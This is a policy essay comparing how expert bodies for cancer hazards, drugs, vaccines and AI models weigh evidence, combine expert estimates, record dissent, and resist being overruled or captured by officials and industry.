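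The Commission has reasons to want its experts to stay quiet. Its AI Office promotes the use of European AI as well as regulating the industry, and most of the frontier companies it regulates are American. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. To avoid a trade dispute, the Commission might prefer not to designate an American model. It would be entitled to consider trade when deciding how to enforce the law, but trade has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. The panel's advice is useful partly because it could show when the Commission had let trade concerns affect its judgment of the danger.

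The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where this would reveal business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The strategic-interests exception is broad enough to cover an embarrassing finding about a trading partner's most valuable company. It is also unclear whether the duty covers alerts, which the regulation does not name among the documents to be published. When the AI Office refuses a request for information, it must give the panel its reasons and report the decision to the AI Board, but the regulation requires neither when it closes an alert. A panel member who revealed confidential details in protest could face dismissal.

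## Weighing evidence and recording dissent: the cases compared

The seven systems compared here, which classify cancer hazards, drugs and AI models, differ in what they count as evidence and in who bears the burden of proof, that is, who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Few show the public how much their experts disagreed. The table omits Britain's AI Security Institute because it tests models without assigning them to tiers.

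| System | Who assesses | Who decides | What counts as evidence | Who carries the burden of proof | Public record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, cancer hazards | outside scientists | the same scientists; governments regulate | studies of people, animals and cancer mechanisms | those who see a hazard | if the group chooses |
| Britain, drugs | ACMD | home secretary and Parliament | medical, social and police evidence | no fixed rule | in 2026, the arguments but not the vote count |
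| United States, drugs | health department and DEA | DEA or attorney general | eight factors and a test of medical use | whoever wants a drug out of Schedule I | in hearings, but not always within agencies |
| United Nations, drugs | WHO's expert committee | 53 governments | reviews of research | whoever wants a change | governments' votes; no rule for the experts |
| AI developers | company staff | usually the chief executive | mostly the company's own tests | varies by company | none |
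| United States, AI | NSA and other agencies | NSA's director | classified cyberattack tests | not public | none |
| European Union, AI | AI Office, advised by 60 experts | European Commission | training compute, then criteria without weights | the developer above the compute threshold, the Commission below it | no duty to keep one |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new AI model. For decades American officials kept marijuana in Schedule I because nobody had produced the trials that the DEA demanded.

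### Rules for handling evidence

A body should fix its criteria before it knows the results. In ordinary risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The American health department instead changed its test of medical use during its marijuana review.

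The criteria also have to be precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same finding. Company frameworks often fall short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for naming the public biology tests it would use without saying what accuracy would be worrying. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, makes a similar complaint about "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

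But precise criteria go out of date, because new models soon reach the top score on old tests. A body can revise its criteria as long as the revision applies only to models it has not yet assessed. If it must change a criterion during a case, it should publish the result under both versions.

The body should also publish its weights separately from its scores, as Nutt's 2010 panel did for drugs, so that a government can change the weights without changing the findings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asks how many deaths would be equivalent to the systematic suppression of voters. A body that puts biological weapons and election interference on one scale needs an answer to that question, which laboratory research cannot provide. The survey also let participants skip dangers they did not know about, except when they gave their overall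 level of concern. This rule is sensible for a panel whose members range from virologists to lawyers.

An expert body should state its confidence separately from severity. IARC's groups show how strong the evidence is, but people regularly misread them as a ranking of danger. A single AI tier can cause the same confusion. Suppose a body is almost certain that one model helps petty fraudsters, and thinks there is a 5% chance that another could help someone start a pandemic. The label "High" could describe either model, but the first needs fraud controls and the second needs tight security and more testing. The 2026 survey separated the two by asking for the probability of each level of harm over five years, under two scenarios. One scenario assumed that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

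Each tier should have an expiry date, as Britain's temporary drug bans do. For AI the period should probably be months. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, while most risk estimates describe a single moment. Participants in their workshop also feared that the field had too few resources to keep up, so a body may miss its deadlines. If the tier then lapsed automatically, a developer could gain by withholding data, but if it continued indefinitely, the expiry date would have no effect. A reasonable compromise is to allow one short extension, with published reasons, and a longer one only if the developer caused the delay.

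The rules must also cover what happens when evidence is missing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The DEA also treated missing evidence as a reason for caution with marijuana, but with worse results, because Schedule I itself made the missing trials hard to run. The right response therefore depends on why the evidence is missing. If a developer withholds results, the body should assume the worst plausible ones, since any other rule rewards secrecy. If the tier itself blocks the research, officials should first make an exception for researchers. Often, though, nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, and the body has to choose a tier without it.

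### A rule for uncertain cases

Suppose a body must choose between a lower and a higher tier for a model that may be dangerous, and let p be the probability that it is. Placing a dangerous model too low costs 20 units, placing a safe one too high costs 1 unit, and a correct placement costs nothing. The expected cost of each choice is:

- lower tier: 20 × p
- higher tier: 1 × (1 − p)

The higher tier is the better choice when 20p > 1 − p, which means when the probability of danger, p, is above 1/21, or about 5%. If p is 10%, the lower tier has an expected loss of 2 and the higher tier 0.9. If wrongly choosing the lower tier is r times as bad as wrongly choosing the higher one, the threshold is 1/(r + 1).

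| Cost of placing too low, compared with too high | Higher tier is right above |
|---|---|
| the same | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 99 times | 1% |

A body that waits until danger is more likely than not treats missing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one as equally bad. How much worse one mistake is than the other also depends on what the tier requires. Wrongly banning a model does far more harm than wrongly asking its developer to report accidents, so a body could reasonably require reports at a 2% probability of danger and block release only at 30%.

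Elected politicians should set the ratio, in public, because the two mistakes hurt different people. A tier that is too low harms the victims of an attack, while one that is too high harms small firms, the developer's shareholders and patients who would have benefited from research done with the model. Experts can estimate each loss, but weighing one group's loss against another's is a value judgment, like setting the weights in the drug rankings. Developers who grade their own models also choose a ratio, whether or not they state it. They have an incentive to choose a lower one than the public would, because they lose sales if the tier is too high, while strangers bear most of the harm if it is too low.

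Politicians should also set the ratio for a whole class of models, before any results arrive. A minister who could cut it from 20 to 5 for one company would raise the threshold for the higher tier from 4.8% to 16.7%, and might get that company's model into the lower tier without disputing any findings. If the ratio is public, everyone can at least see such a change, and it counts as an override rather than capture.

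This arithmetic does not supply the probability, which is the hardest part to estimate. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, because none has happened. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may give only lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, while decisions about thresholds may need cautious upper estimates. Most methods also assume that the steps of an attack are independent. Suppose an attack has two steps and an AI model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do both is 4%, just below the threshold. But a model that writes good malware is probably also good at evading detection, and if the two abilities always went together, the chance would be 20%. A body that published only one of these figures would hide the assumption that decided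 the tier.

### Twelve experts and one threshold

The same expert estimates can also put a model in different tiers, depending on how the body combines them. Suppose it asks twelve experts for the probability that a model is dangerous. Nine answer 2% and three answer 40%. The median is 2%, and the mean is (9 × 2 + 3 × 40) / 12 = 11.5%. If the higher tier starts at 10%, the mean puts the model in that tier and the median puts it in the lower one. Another standard method, averaging the logarithms of the odds, gives 4.65%, which is below that threshold and just below the 4.76% line from the 20-to-1 rule. The body therefore has to choose its method before it sees the estimates.

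The best way to combine experts' judgments depends partly on why the experts disagree. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts have each seen the coin land heads once, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If they saw the same toss, 2/3 is also the right combined answer. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the right answer is 3/4, higher than either expert's estimate.

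If the three worried experts had worked with dangerous viruses and noticed something the others could not, the group's estimate should move towards theirs, perhaps further than any average would take it. If all twelve had read the same test results and three were just more pessimistic, an average would be sensible. The experts' estimates would look identical in both cases, so the body also needs each expert's written reasons.

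The mean fits the error-cost rule best because, if each expert is equally likely to be right, it equals the overall probability of danger. The median ignores how worried the minority is, so it would still be 2% if those three experts had said 90%. But the mean gives a single member a lot of power. With a threshold of 4.76%, one expert who says 60% outweighs eleven who say zero, because the mean is 5%. An official who wanted a strict tier would need only one ally on the panel.

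An official who wanted a lenient tier could try replacing the worried experts. Replacing one of the three with someone who estimates 2% would lower the mean to 8.3%, below the 10% threshold. Under the 4.76% threshold, the official would have to replace all three, because the mean stays at 5.2% if even one remains. A low threshold is harder to get around by replacing members, but easier for one alarmist to trigger. The body could make the latter less likely by requiring experts with extreme estimates to answer their colleagues' objections in writing.

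### Consensus texts, votes and structured estimates

A consensus text gives politicians one statement that they can't easily pick apart, and it makes members address each other's arguments. It can also hide the information that decides the tier. The twelve experts would probably agree that danger is "unlikely but possible", which fits a probability of either 2% or 11.5%.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accuse the United Nations' forty-member AI panel of smoothing over disagreement. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but its report noted only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it handles minority positions, what it counts as consensus, and how confident it is in each claim. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's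 *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested notes of dissenting opinions and a two-thirds vote where consensus failed. It also proposed letting an advisory council revise the report's wording by two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. Such revisions are dangerous because changing a finding to win support is close to capture unless the experts' original text stays public.

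Votes leave a clearer record, as the FDA's committees of outside experts show. They vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug, and the agency may disagree. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with the committees 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter. A later study, summarised in RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, covered only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA more often approved a drug after a negative vote than refused one after a positive vote. The difference may come from the kinds of product each study covered. In 2025 the agency went against its committees in three of seven cases, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings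 in 2025*. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

Researchers could count these disagreements only because the committees had voted. Nobody outside OpenAI can count such disagreements for its Safety Advisory Group. The drug-safety newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* argues that without a vote, an agency or a company could more easily slant its account of the discussion, and that a vote makes the agency more likely to explain its reasons when it disagrees with the committee.

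A yes-or-no vote on whether an AI system is dangerous mixes members' estimates of the probability of danger with their views on how bad a mistake would be. Two experts who both see a 5% chance of danger may vote differently because one of them fears a missed danger more. Members should therefore vote on factual questions, such as whether the probability exceeds 5%, and let politicians decide how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms. A nine-to-three vote also does not show how worried the three are, so the minority should be able to publish its estimate and reasons. The EU's scientific panel does not have to publish minority views on its alerts, although under the European Commission's rules three members can ask the chair for a hearing with outside witnesses. The chair may refuse, but the conclusions of any hearing must be public.

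Structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting numerical estimates, preserves more of the disagreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Like Nutt's 2007 panel, the experts make estimates alone, discuss their differences and then revise them. They also write down the reasons for their first estimates, and the organisers summarise that round with the median to limit the effect of outliers. With the twelve experts, the median would be 2%, but the three who estimated 40% would still have to explain their estimate in the discussion.

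*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* argues that committees and the Delphi method remove uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. That criticism is too harsh on IDEA, a modified Delphi procedure that lets experts keep their own estimates. In the classical model, which the paper favours, experts give a range as well as a best guess. More weight goes to those who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

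The evidence for giving some experts more weight is mixed. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* describes a check on 62 elicitation studies that set the weights using some of the seed questions, whose answers were already known, and tested them on the rest. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* concludes that such checks favour weighting by performance. It adds that they all concern measurable quantities, such as a rate or an amount, whereas an AI body needs the probability of an event. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* reports that when WHO used performance weighting on contaminated food, it gave narrower, more informative ranges than equal weighting but tended to be less accurate. The least accurate experts often gave the narrowest ranges.

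An AI body could begin by giving its experts equal weight and scoring their forecasts on questions that will later be settled, such as whether the next model will break into a particular test network. The scores would show which experts are consistently overconfident, though a good score would not prove that someone can judge the risk of a pandemic.

Eliciting estimates from experts is slow and expensive, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that few people understand both AI and the dangers in question. Some researchers use language models to simulate experts instead. The simulated estimates can be close to human ones, but the models are built like the ones under assessment and might be biased in their favour. At the very least, a company's model should have no part in setting that company's tier.

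### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for policymakers. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the procedures for the first edition. Writers had to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. If the advisory panel could not reach consensus on a draft, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix.

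The May 2024 interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* has a page of "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. He found the report's tone excessively negative and considered its lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither entry addresses how likely a danger is. The main text says only that experts have no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes are or when they might happen.

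The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that its 96 experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues took up reviewers' comments "where appropriate", and the table of contents lists no section for differing views. The 2024 procedures covered only the first report, so this breaks no rule. But readers can't easily tell whether the nominees agreed with the text or the chair overruled them.

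This approach is adequate for a literature review that makes no policy recommendations, because such a review can describe a dispute without resolving it. But a classification body has to choose a tier. It could adopt the 2024 right to have an objection published, but it should also publish how many experts gave each estimate.

### Does published dissent lead to inaction?

A consensus text gives opponents of action less to quote than a text that records dissent. Tobacco companies exploited scientific disagreement about smoking and cancer for decades, and opponents of moving marijuana out of Schedule I relied heavily on the DEA's dissenting pharmacologist. Voters who hear that experts are split may also conclude that nobody knows the answer.

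This is a good objection when the body acts only on near-certainty, since any dissenter can then block a decision. It is much weaker when politicians have fixed a ratio in advance. Under the 20-to-1 rule, three worried experts out of twelve are enough to put the model in the higher tier, so their dissent is the reason to act. Three sceptics have less influence, because even if they say zero, they lower the mean by only a quarter. If the other nine say 7%, the mean is 5.25% and the model still goes in the higher tier. A larger group of sceptics could change the result, as it should if its reasons are good.

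Publishing dissent also shows where more work may be needed. Sayash Kapoor, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, said in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that the areas where experts disagree often need more work. Hiding dissent can backfire. FDA staff failed to pass on doubts about MDMA in 1984, but the doubts became public anyway and make the evaluation look worse than an open disagreement would have.

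Experts may be less frank if a minister or a future employer can look up their estimates. A body can publish each estimate and its reasons under a number instead of a name. But outsiders then can't check whether the sceptics have ties to the developer, so an independent auditor should have the names and check them against the members' declared interests.

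## Who can overrule or remove the experts: the cases compared

There are good reasons to let an official overrule expert advice. A tier has legal force and can lengthen a prison sentence or delay a product, and in a democracy the person who imposes such consequences should answer to voters. Assigning a tier also involves value choices, on which experts have no special authority, and voters can remove a minister who chooses badly but cannot remove an expert. Ministers must also consider matters outside the experts' remit, as Theresa May did when she banned khat partly to keep smugglers from using Britain as a base.

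The arguments for letting an official override the experts do not justify letting the official alter their finding. If a minister has arranged for the finding to match the decision, voters see no disagreement for the minister to justify, and the power to override loses the accountability that supported it.

Sheila Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies, complicates this reply by arguing that regulation has no natural line between science and policy. Advisers and officials negotiate one case by case, and each side may have reasons to call a disputed question scientific or political. The meaning of "accepted medical use" was such a question, since the DEA and Judge Young each had a plausible claim about who should settle it. A body can still protect its finding, but it needs a dated text in the experts' own words, from before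 the official acted, so that outsiders can argue about where the line should have been.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes several roles for scientists who give advice. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions, an issue advocate argues for one policy, and an honest broker sets out a range of policies and their likely effects. Pielke warns about advocates who present a political preference as if the science required it. Alan Johnson's complaint in 2009 was, in effect, that his science arbiter had become an issue advocate. A classification body is open to the same complaint if it publishes only a recommended tier. Publishing the finding first and then the case for each tier is safer, as the British council nearly did in its 2026 report on ketamine.

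Research on independent agencies suggests that politicians can benefit from findings they cannot control. Giandomenico Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) distinguishes agents, who carry out a politician's wishes, from trustees, who are useful because they can ignore those wishes. Central banks are the usual example of trustees. Investors are more likely to believe a promise of low inflation if the government cannot order an interest-rate cut before an election. A ministry that enforces tiers can be an agent, but a body that assesses danger is more useful as a trustee. When it clears a domestic company's AI model, foreign governments will believe the finding only if they think nobody could have ordered it.

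### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts who advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Its work is close to classification, though it does not grade dangers. It sorts vaccines into categories, such as routine for everyone or a matter for patient and doctor to decide together, and these categories have consequences under federal law.

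On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee, ACIP, accusing it of being too close to the vaccine industry. According to KFF Health News' *Kennedy's Take on Vaccine Science Fractures Cohesive National Public Health Strategies*, he said his leadership changes would restore trust in federal health agencies. He appointed the first replacements two days later. Appointments had previously taken about two years and involved applications, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee, according to *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) from Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families.

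In June 2025 the new committee voted to end the use of thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines. In September it voted to change COVID-19 vaccination from a routine recommendation to an individual decision, and in December it did the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the childhood vaccine schedule much further without going through the committee.

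Kennedy had a strong reason to want control of the committee's votes, because Congress had written ACIP into several laws. Insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient, and its recommendations also determine coverage under Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), a programme of free vaccines for children, and veterans' benefits. Many state laws also refer to the recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*. A few committee votes could therefore change who pays for a vaccine across the country without a vote in Congress. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, also publishes a vaccine schedule, but those laws do not refer to it.

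If an AI classification body's vote triggers legal duties automatically, anyone who wants to change those duties has to control the vote. Officials can ignore a vote that has no legal effect, as they could ignore CAISI. A law can avoid both outcomes by requiring a published expert finding and then leaving the decision to a named official. An official who can lawfully reject advice has less to gain from replacing the advisers, and British home secretaries have repeatedly rejected advice without purging the whole council. They may still dismiss an individual adviser, as Johnson did when David Nutt continued to defend advice that the government had already rejected.

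### The court rulings and the rival advice

The pediatricians' academy and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the new members' appointments, all the votes they had taken and O'Neill's cuts. This restored the June 2024 schedule. Murphy relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be "fairly balanced". He found that only six of the 15 members seemed to have any meaningful experience with vaccines, and that at least six had no relevant expertise. He also found that Kennedy had dropped the usual screening without giving a reason. In Murphy's view, O'Neill could not bypass the committee, because Congress had named it in the statutes. He called the bypass "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee", as quoted in Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine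 Recommendations*.

The ruling is preliminary, and the government appealed only against the block on appointments. Its lawyers argued in their *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) that Murphy had created a template for "judicial credentialing" of advisory committees across the government. This objection is serious because judges have no special skill in recognising a vaccine expert, and a judge with different politics could use the same method against a well-chosen panel. At the appeal hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law let him block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

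By then the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Murphy could suspend the new members, but the 17 old ones did not return, so the committee lacked the quorum it needed to recommend that season's flu vaccines. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) described federal decision-making on vaccines as stalled.

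President Trump then bypassed the committee. In an executive order of 10 August, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), he blamed the litigation for delays, issued a list of 11 immunisations for all children and assigned future reassessments to a task force in Kennedy's department. The order did not immediately change what insurers must cover, according to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). The statutes that made the committee a target for capture also limited what the president could do without it.

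Meanwhile, states and medical societies had begun to issue their own advice. In September 2025, for example, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to make joint recommendations. KFF Health News described this as the break-up of a three-decade-old national policy. By August 2026, pharmacists had one set of guidance from the White House and another from the pediatricians' academy, according to Drug Topics (2026). Doctors who distrusted the federal advice had other advice to follow, but patients had to decide which experts to believe, and their decision could depend on where they lived.

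### Choosing and removing the members

The same institution often chooses the experts, can remove them and can reject their advice.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who can remove them early | Who can overrule them | Duty to give public reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's drug advisers | home secretary | home secretary, on any ground | home secretary and Parliament | a written promise, not a law |
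| US vaccine committee | health secretary | health secretary, on any ground | CDC's director | yes, under general administrative law |
| WHO's drug committee | WHO's secretariat | no rule in the drug treaties | 53 governments | none |
| EU's AI panel | European Commission | European Commission, on listed grounds | European Commission | none when it closes an alert |
| US AI testing centre | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | any official, by ignoring its results | none |
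| OpenAI's safety advisers | OpenAI | OpenAI | chief executive or a designee, then the board | none |

**Appointment by several bodies** would have prevented Kennedy from replacing the committee in two days. State health departments, medical societies and the National Academy of Sciences could each have filled some of the seats. The rule would also have weakened the political vetting of British drug advisers in 2019. It works only if no single appointer fills a majority of the seats. Four bodies appoint the UN's new drug panel, but governments fill ten of its 19 seats. Officials can get around the rule by leaving their own seats empty until the panel cannot meet. The US Constitution lets only the president, the courts and heads of departments appoint officials with real executive power. Outside bodies could therefore nominate, but not appoint, the members of a US body that made binding decisions.

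**Staggered terms** delay a takeover. If twelve members serve six-year terms and two terms end each year, a president who appoints only loyalists has six seats after three years and eight after four, and so gains a majority only in the last year of the presidential term. With four-year terms, three seats open each year and the president has nine of the twelve after three years. But staggering doesn't help if an official can dismiss everyone at once, as happened in 2025 to ACIP, whose members served overlapping terms.

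Officials can also let the terms run out. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee, a separate body whose members used to serve staggered four-year terms, last met in September 2024. Every term has since expired, so Kennedy can choose all the members of a new committee, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). In July 2026 his department also rewrote the committee's charter to include alternatives to vaccination. If members had stayed in office until they were replaced, the committee would still have had members. The EU's AI panel doesn't stagger terms, so all 60 members' terms will end together in 2028.

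**Removal protection** limits the grounds for dismissal. It would have prevented Kennedy's mass dismissal and probably Nutt's dismissal in 2009, unless a court had accepted that Nutt's lecture amounted to misconduct. Neither the British nor the American experts had this protection. An official can evade it by refusing to renew a term, abolishing the body or giving its work to someone else. The Supreme Court has now made it much weaker in the United States.

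### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress cannot require a president to have cause for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had let Congress protect the commissioners (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to remove the officers who use it. The FTC uses executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues in court.

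An American commission that put AI models into tiers and punished companies for breaking the rules would do the same things. Congress could write removal protection into the commission's statute, but a president could probably ignore it. The court did protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, on the same day. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the justices ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could remain a governor while her case continues. They relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI body would not have.

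A panel that only assesses danger has a better chance of keeping its protection from removal. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and scientists who publish a finding about a model don't do that. But this is uncertain, because the earlier exception for expert agencies without much executive power came from *Humphrey's Executor* itself. The court also left open whether a president can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as the head of a department, and whether Congress can still protect them.

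Congress would therefore do better to protect the people who make the finding and accept that the president can dismiss the official who decides. It could also put the assessors in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head only Congress can remove.

The Congressional Research Service lists other tools Congress could use, including Senate approval for members, a quorum (a minimum number present before the body can act) and a supermajority (more than a simple majority) for decisions. A quorum rule can backfire, since an official who dislikes the advice may be content with a committee that cannot meet. A supermajority rule protects the minority party only while its members have seats, and a president can now dismiss them. General rules about how agencies reach decisions look more durable, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power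 to make them. A duty to publish the finding, wait and then give reasons would probably survive where job protection would not.

*Slaughter* does not apply in Europe. The UK Parliament could limit the home secretary's grounds for dismissing drug advisers with a short amendment to the 1971 Act, and the European Commission could add a right to a hearing to its panel's rules.

### Reasons, publication and votes

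Under a **comply-or-explain** rule, an official may reject expert advice only by publishing reasons. Britain's drug advisers have had a version of this rule since the promises that followed Nutt's dismissal. It would have made the biggest difference at the United Nations in 2020, when governments rejected seven of WHO's eight recommendations on cannabis without having to say why. If they had been required to explain their votes, each could have lost face by admitting that it had voted with a bloc.

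British ministers have gotten around the rule in three ways. They answered the council on ecstasy without contradicting its findings, accepted its advice on opioid treatment while, by Alex Stevens's account, cutting the money for it, and left its 2026 ketamine report unanswered for months. A better rule would require an answer to each finding by a deadline and put the recommended tier into effect if none came. This default would stop officials from blocking a new tier by doing nothing, though it would not force a government to spend money on treatment. An official could end the default by publishing an explanation.

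**Publishing the experts' finding before any decision** puts their conclusion on record before officials have a stake in it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, describes a similar practice in Sweden, where the Lagrådet, a council of senior judges, publishes its opinion on a bill before parliament votes but cannot stop the bill. A published assessment would have been most useful in the June 2026 dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models, although in such an emergency it might have to follow the decision.

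The rule cannot stop a politician from announcing a preference, as Gordon Brown did on cannabis in 2008. An official can also order a finding to fit a policy. In December 2025 Trump issued a memorandum about aligning childhood vaccine recommendations with those of peer countries. The health department then found in an assessment that the United States recommended more vaccines than any of them. Other countries' practices are relevant evidence, but Trump had chosen the comparison and the direction of change before the assessors began.

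**A legislative vote to override** the experts would make elected representatives take responsibility for departing from their finding. In Britain both Houses voted on nitrous oxide, but the government had a majority and was able to override its drug advisers' recommendation. In the United States, requiring Congress to approve any departure from a committee's findings would have blocked O'Neill's January memo. The requirement would need careful drafting, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. In the simplest version, a tier that contradicts the finding would have no effect until Congress passed a law approving it. Officials could still get around the requirement by using emergency powers, or an old section of another statute, as the Justice Department did with medical marijuana in April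 2026.

### Money, courts and second opinions

**A body's own staff and budget** make it harder for officials to silence it quietly. CAISI had neither, so the White House could reportedly tell it to stop publishing and move some of its senior people. Congress could have given CAISI a protected budget and a legal duty to publish, and officials would then have had to break the law publicly to silence it. A government can get around this safeguard by requesting less money the next year. The EU's panel also lacks the safeguard, because it depends on the AI Office for its staff and its members' fees.

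**Court review** changed more in the vaccine case than any other safeguard, but it was slow. Murphy ruled 280 days after Kennedy dismissed the committee, by which time the replacements had voted at three meetings and the CDC had rewritten the schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a ruling that took as long could come after a company had replaced the model in question. Courts also need something to examine, and the NSA director's designations are secret. Trump's orders on AI and on vaccines both contain a clause denying that they create enforceable rights. The Supreme Court decided in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, on which Murphy partly relied, does not cover the president, so moving a decision from an agency to the White House makes it harder to challenge.

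**A second body that can repeat the assessment** makes capturing the first less useful. Nutt's independent committee scored drugs within a year of his dismissal, and the pediatricians' academy kept publishing a vaccine schedule. Officials can pressure the second body too. The health department ended grants to the academy, and a federal judge found that this was probably retaliation for its advocacy of childhood vaccines and gender-affirming care, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Barred From Ending Pediatric Group's Funding for Now* (2026). The judge still allowed the department to end grants for "demonstrably nonretaliatory reasons" (Howell, 2026, *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*), so officials could try again on those grounds.

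Anyone giving a second opinion on an AI system would need a legal right of access to unreleased models. The best arrangement may be two public institutes in different countries, since no single government could silence both.

### Industry and the experts' own interests

Rules that protect experts from ministers can also protect experts who are too close to the firms they assess. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing any supervisor of AI companies by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They illustrate the test with two failures. Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions to audit its accounts, Andersen signed them, and both firms collapsed. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not offer these cases as proof that rules from other industries will work for AI. They disclose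 that three of them work on tools for the kind of review they recommend.

The test is still useful. OpenAI's internal advisers fail both halves, since the company employs them and can dismiss them. The draft Great American AI Act would allow developers to choose and pay private auditors, who would then fail the half about money, though licensing by CAISI would be some check. Britain's AI Security Institute passes with respect to industry because taxpayers fund it, but ministers control its budget and leadership. The Federal Reserve is better protected from political pressure than any of these.

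Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body that would judge companies' public accounts of who controls their AI systems, without inspecting the models. It would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. AI laboratories and large investors would pay into a common pool, with no contributor supplying more than 20% of it. The body would need two years of funding before it published its first judgement.

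The 20% cap needs at least five contributors to work. If five laboratories each paid a fifth, no single one could buy a verdict, but together they would supply the whole budget and might share an interest in lenient judgements. If one left in protest, the other four would each have to pay 25%, which exceeds the cap, unless the body found new funders. A compulsory industry levy set by law would avoid that problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a voluntary contract binds only those who sign it, and that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw.

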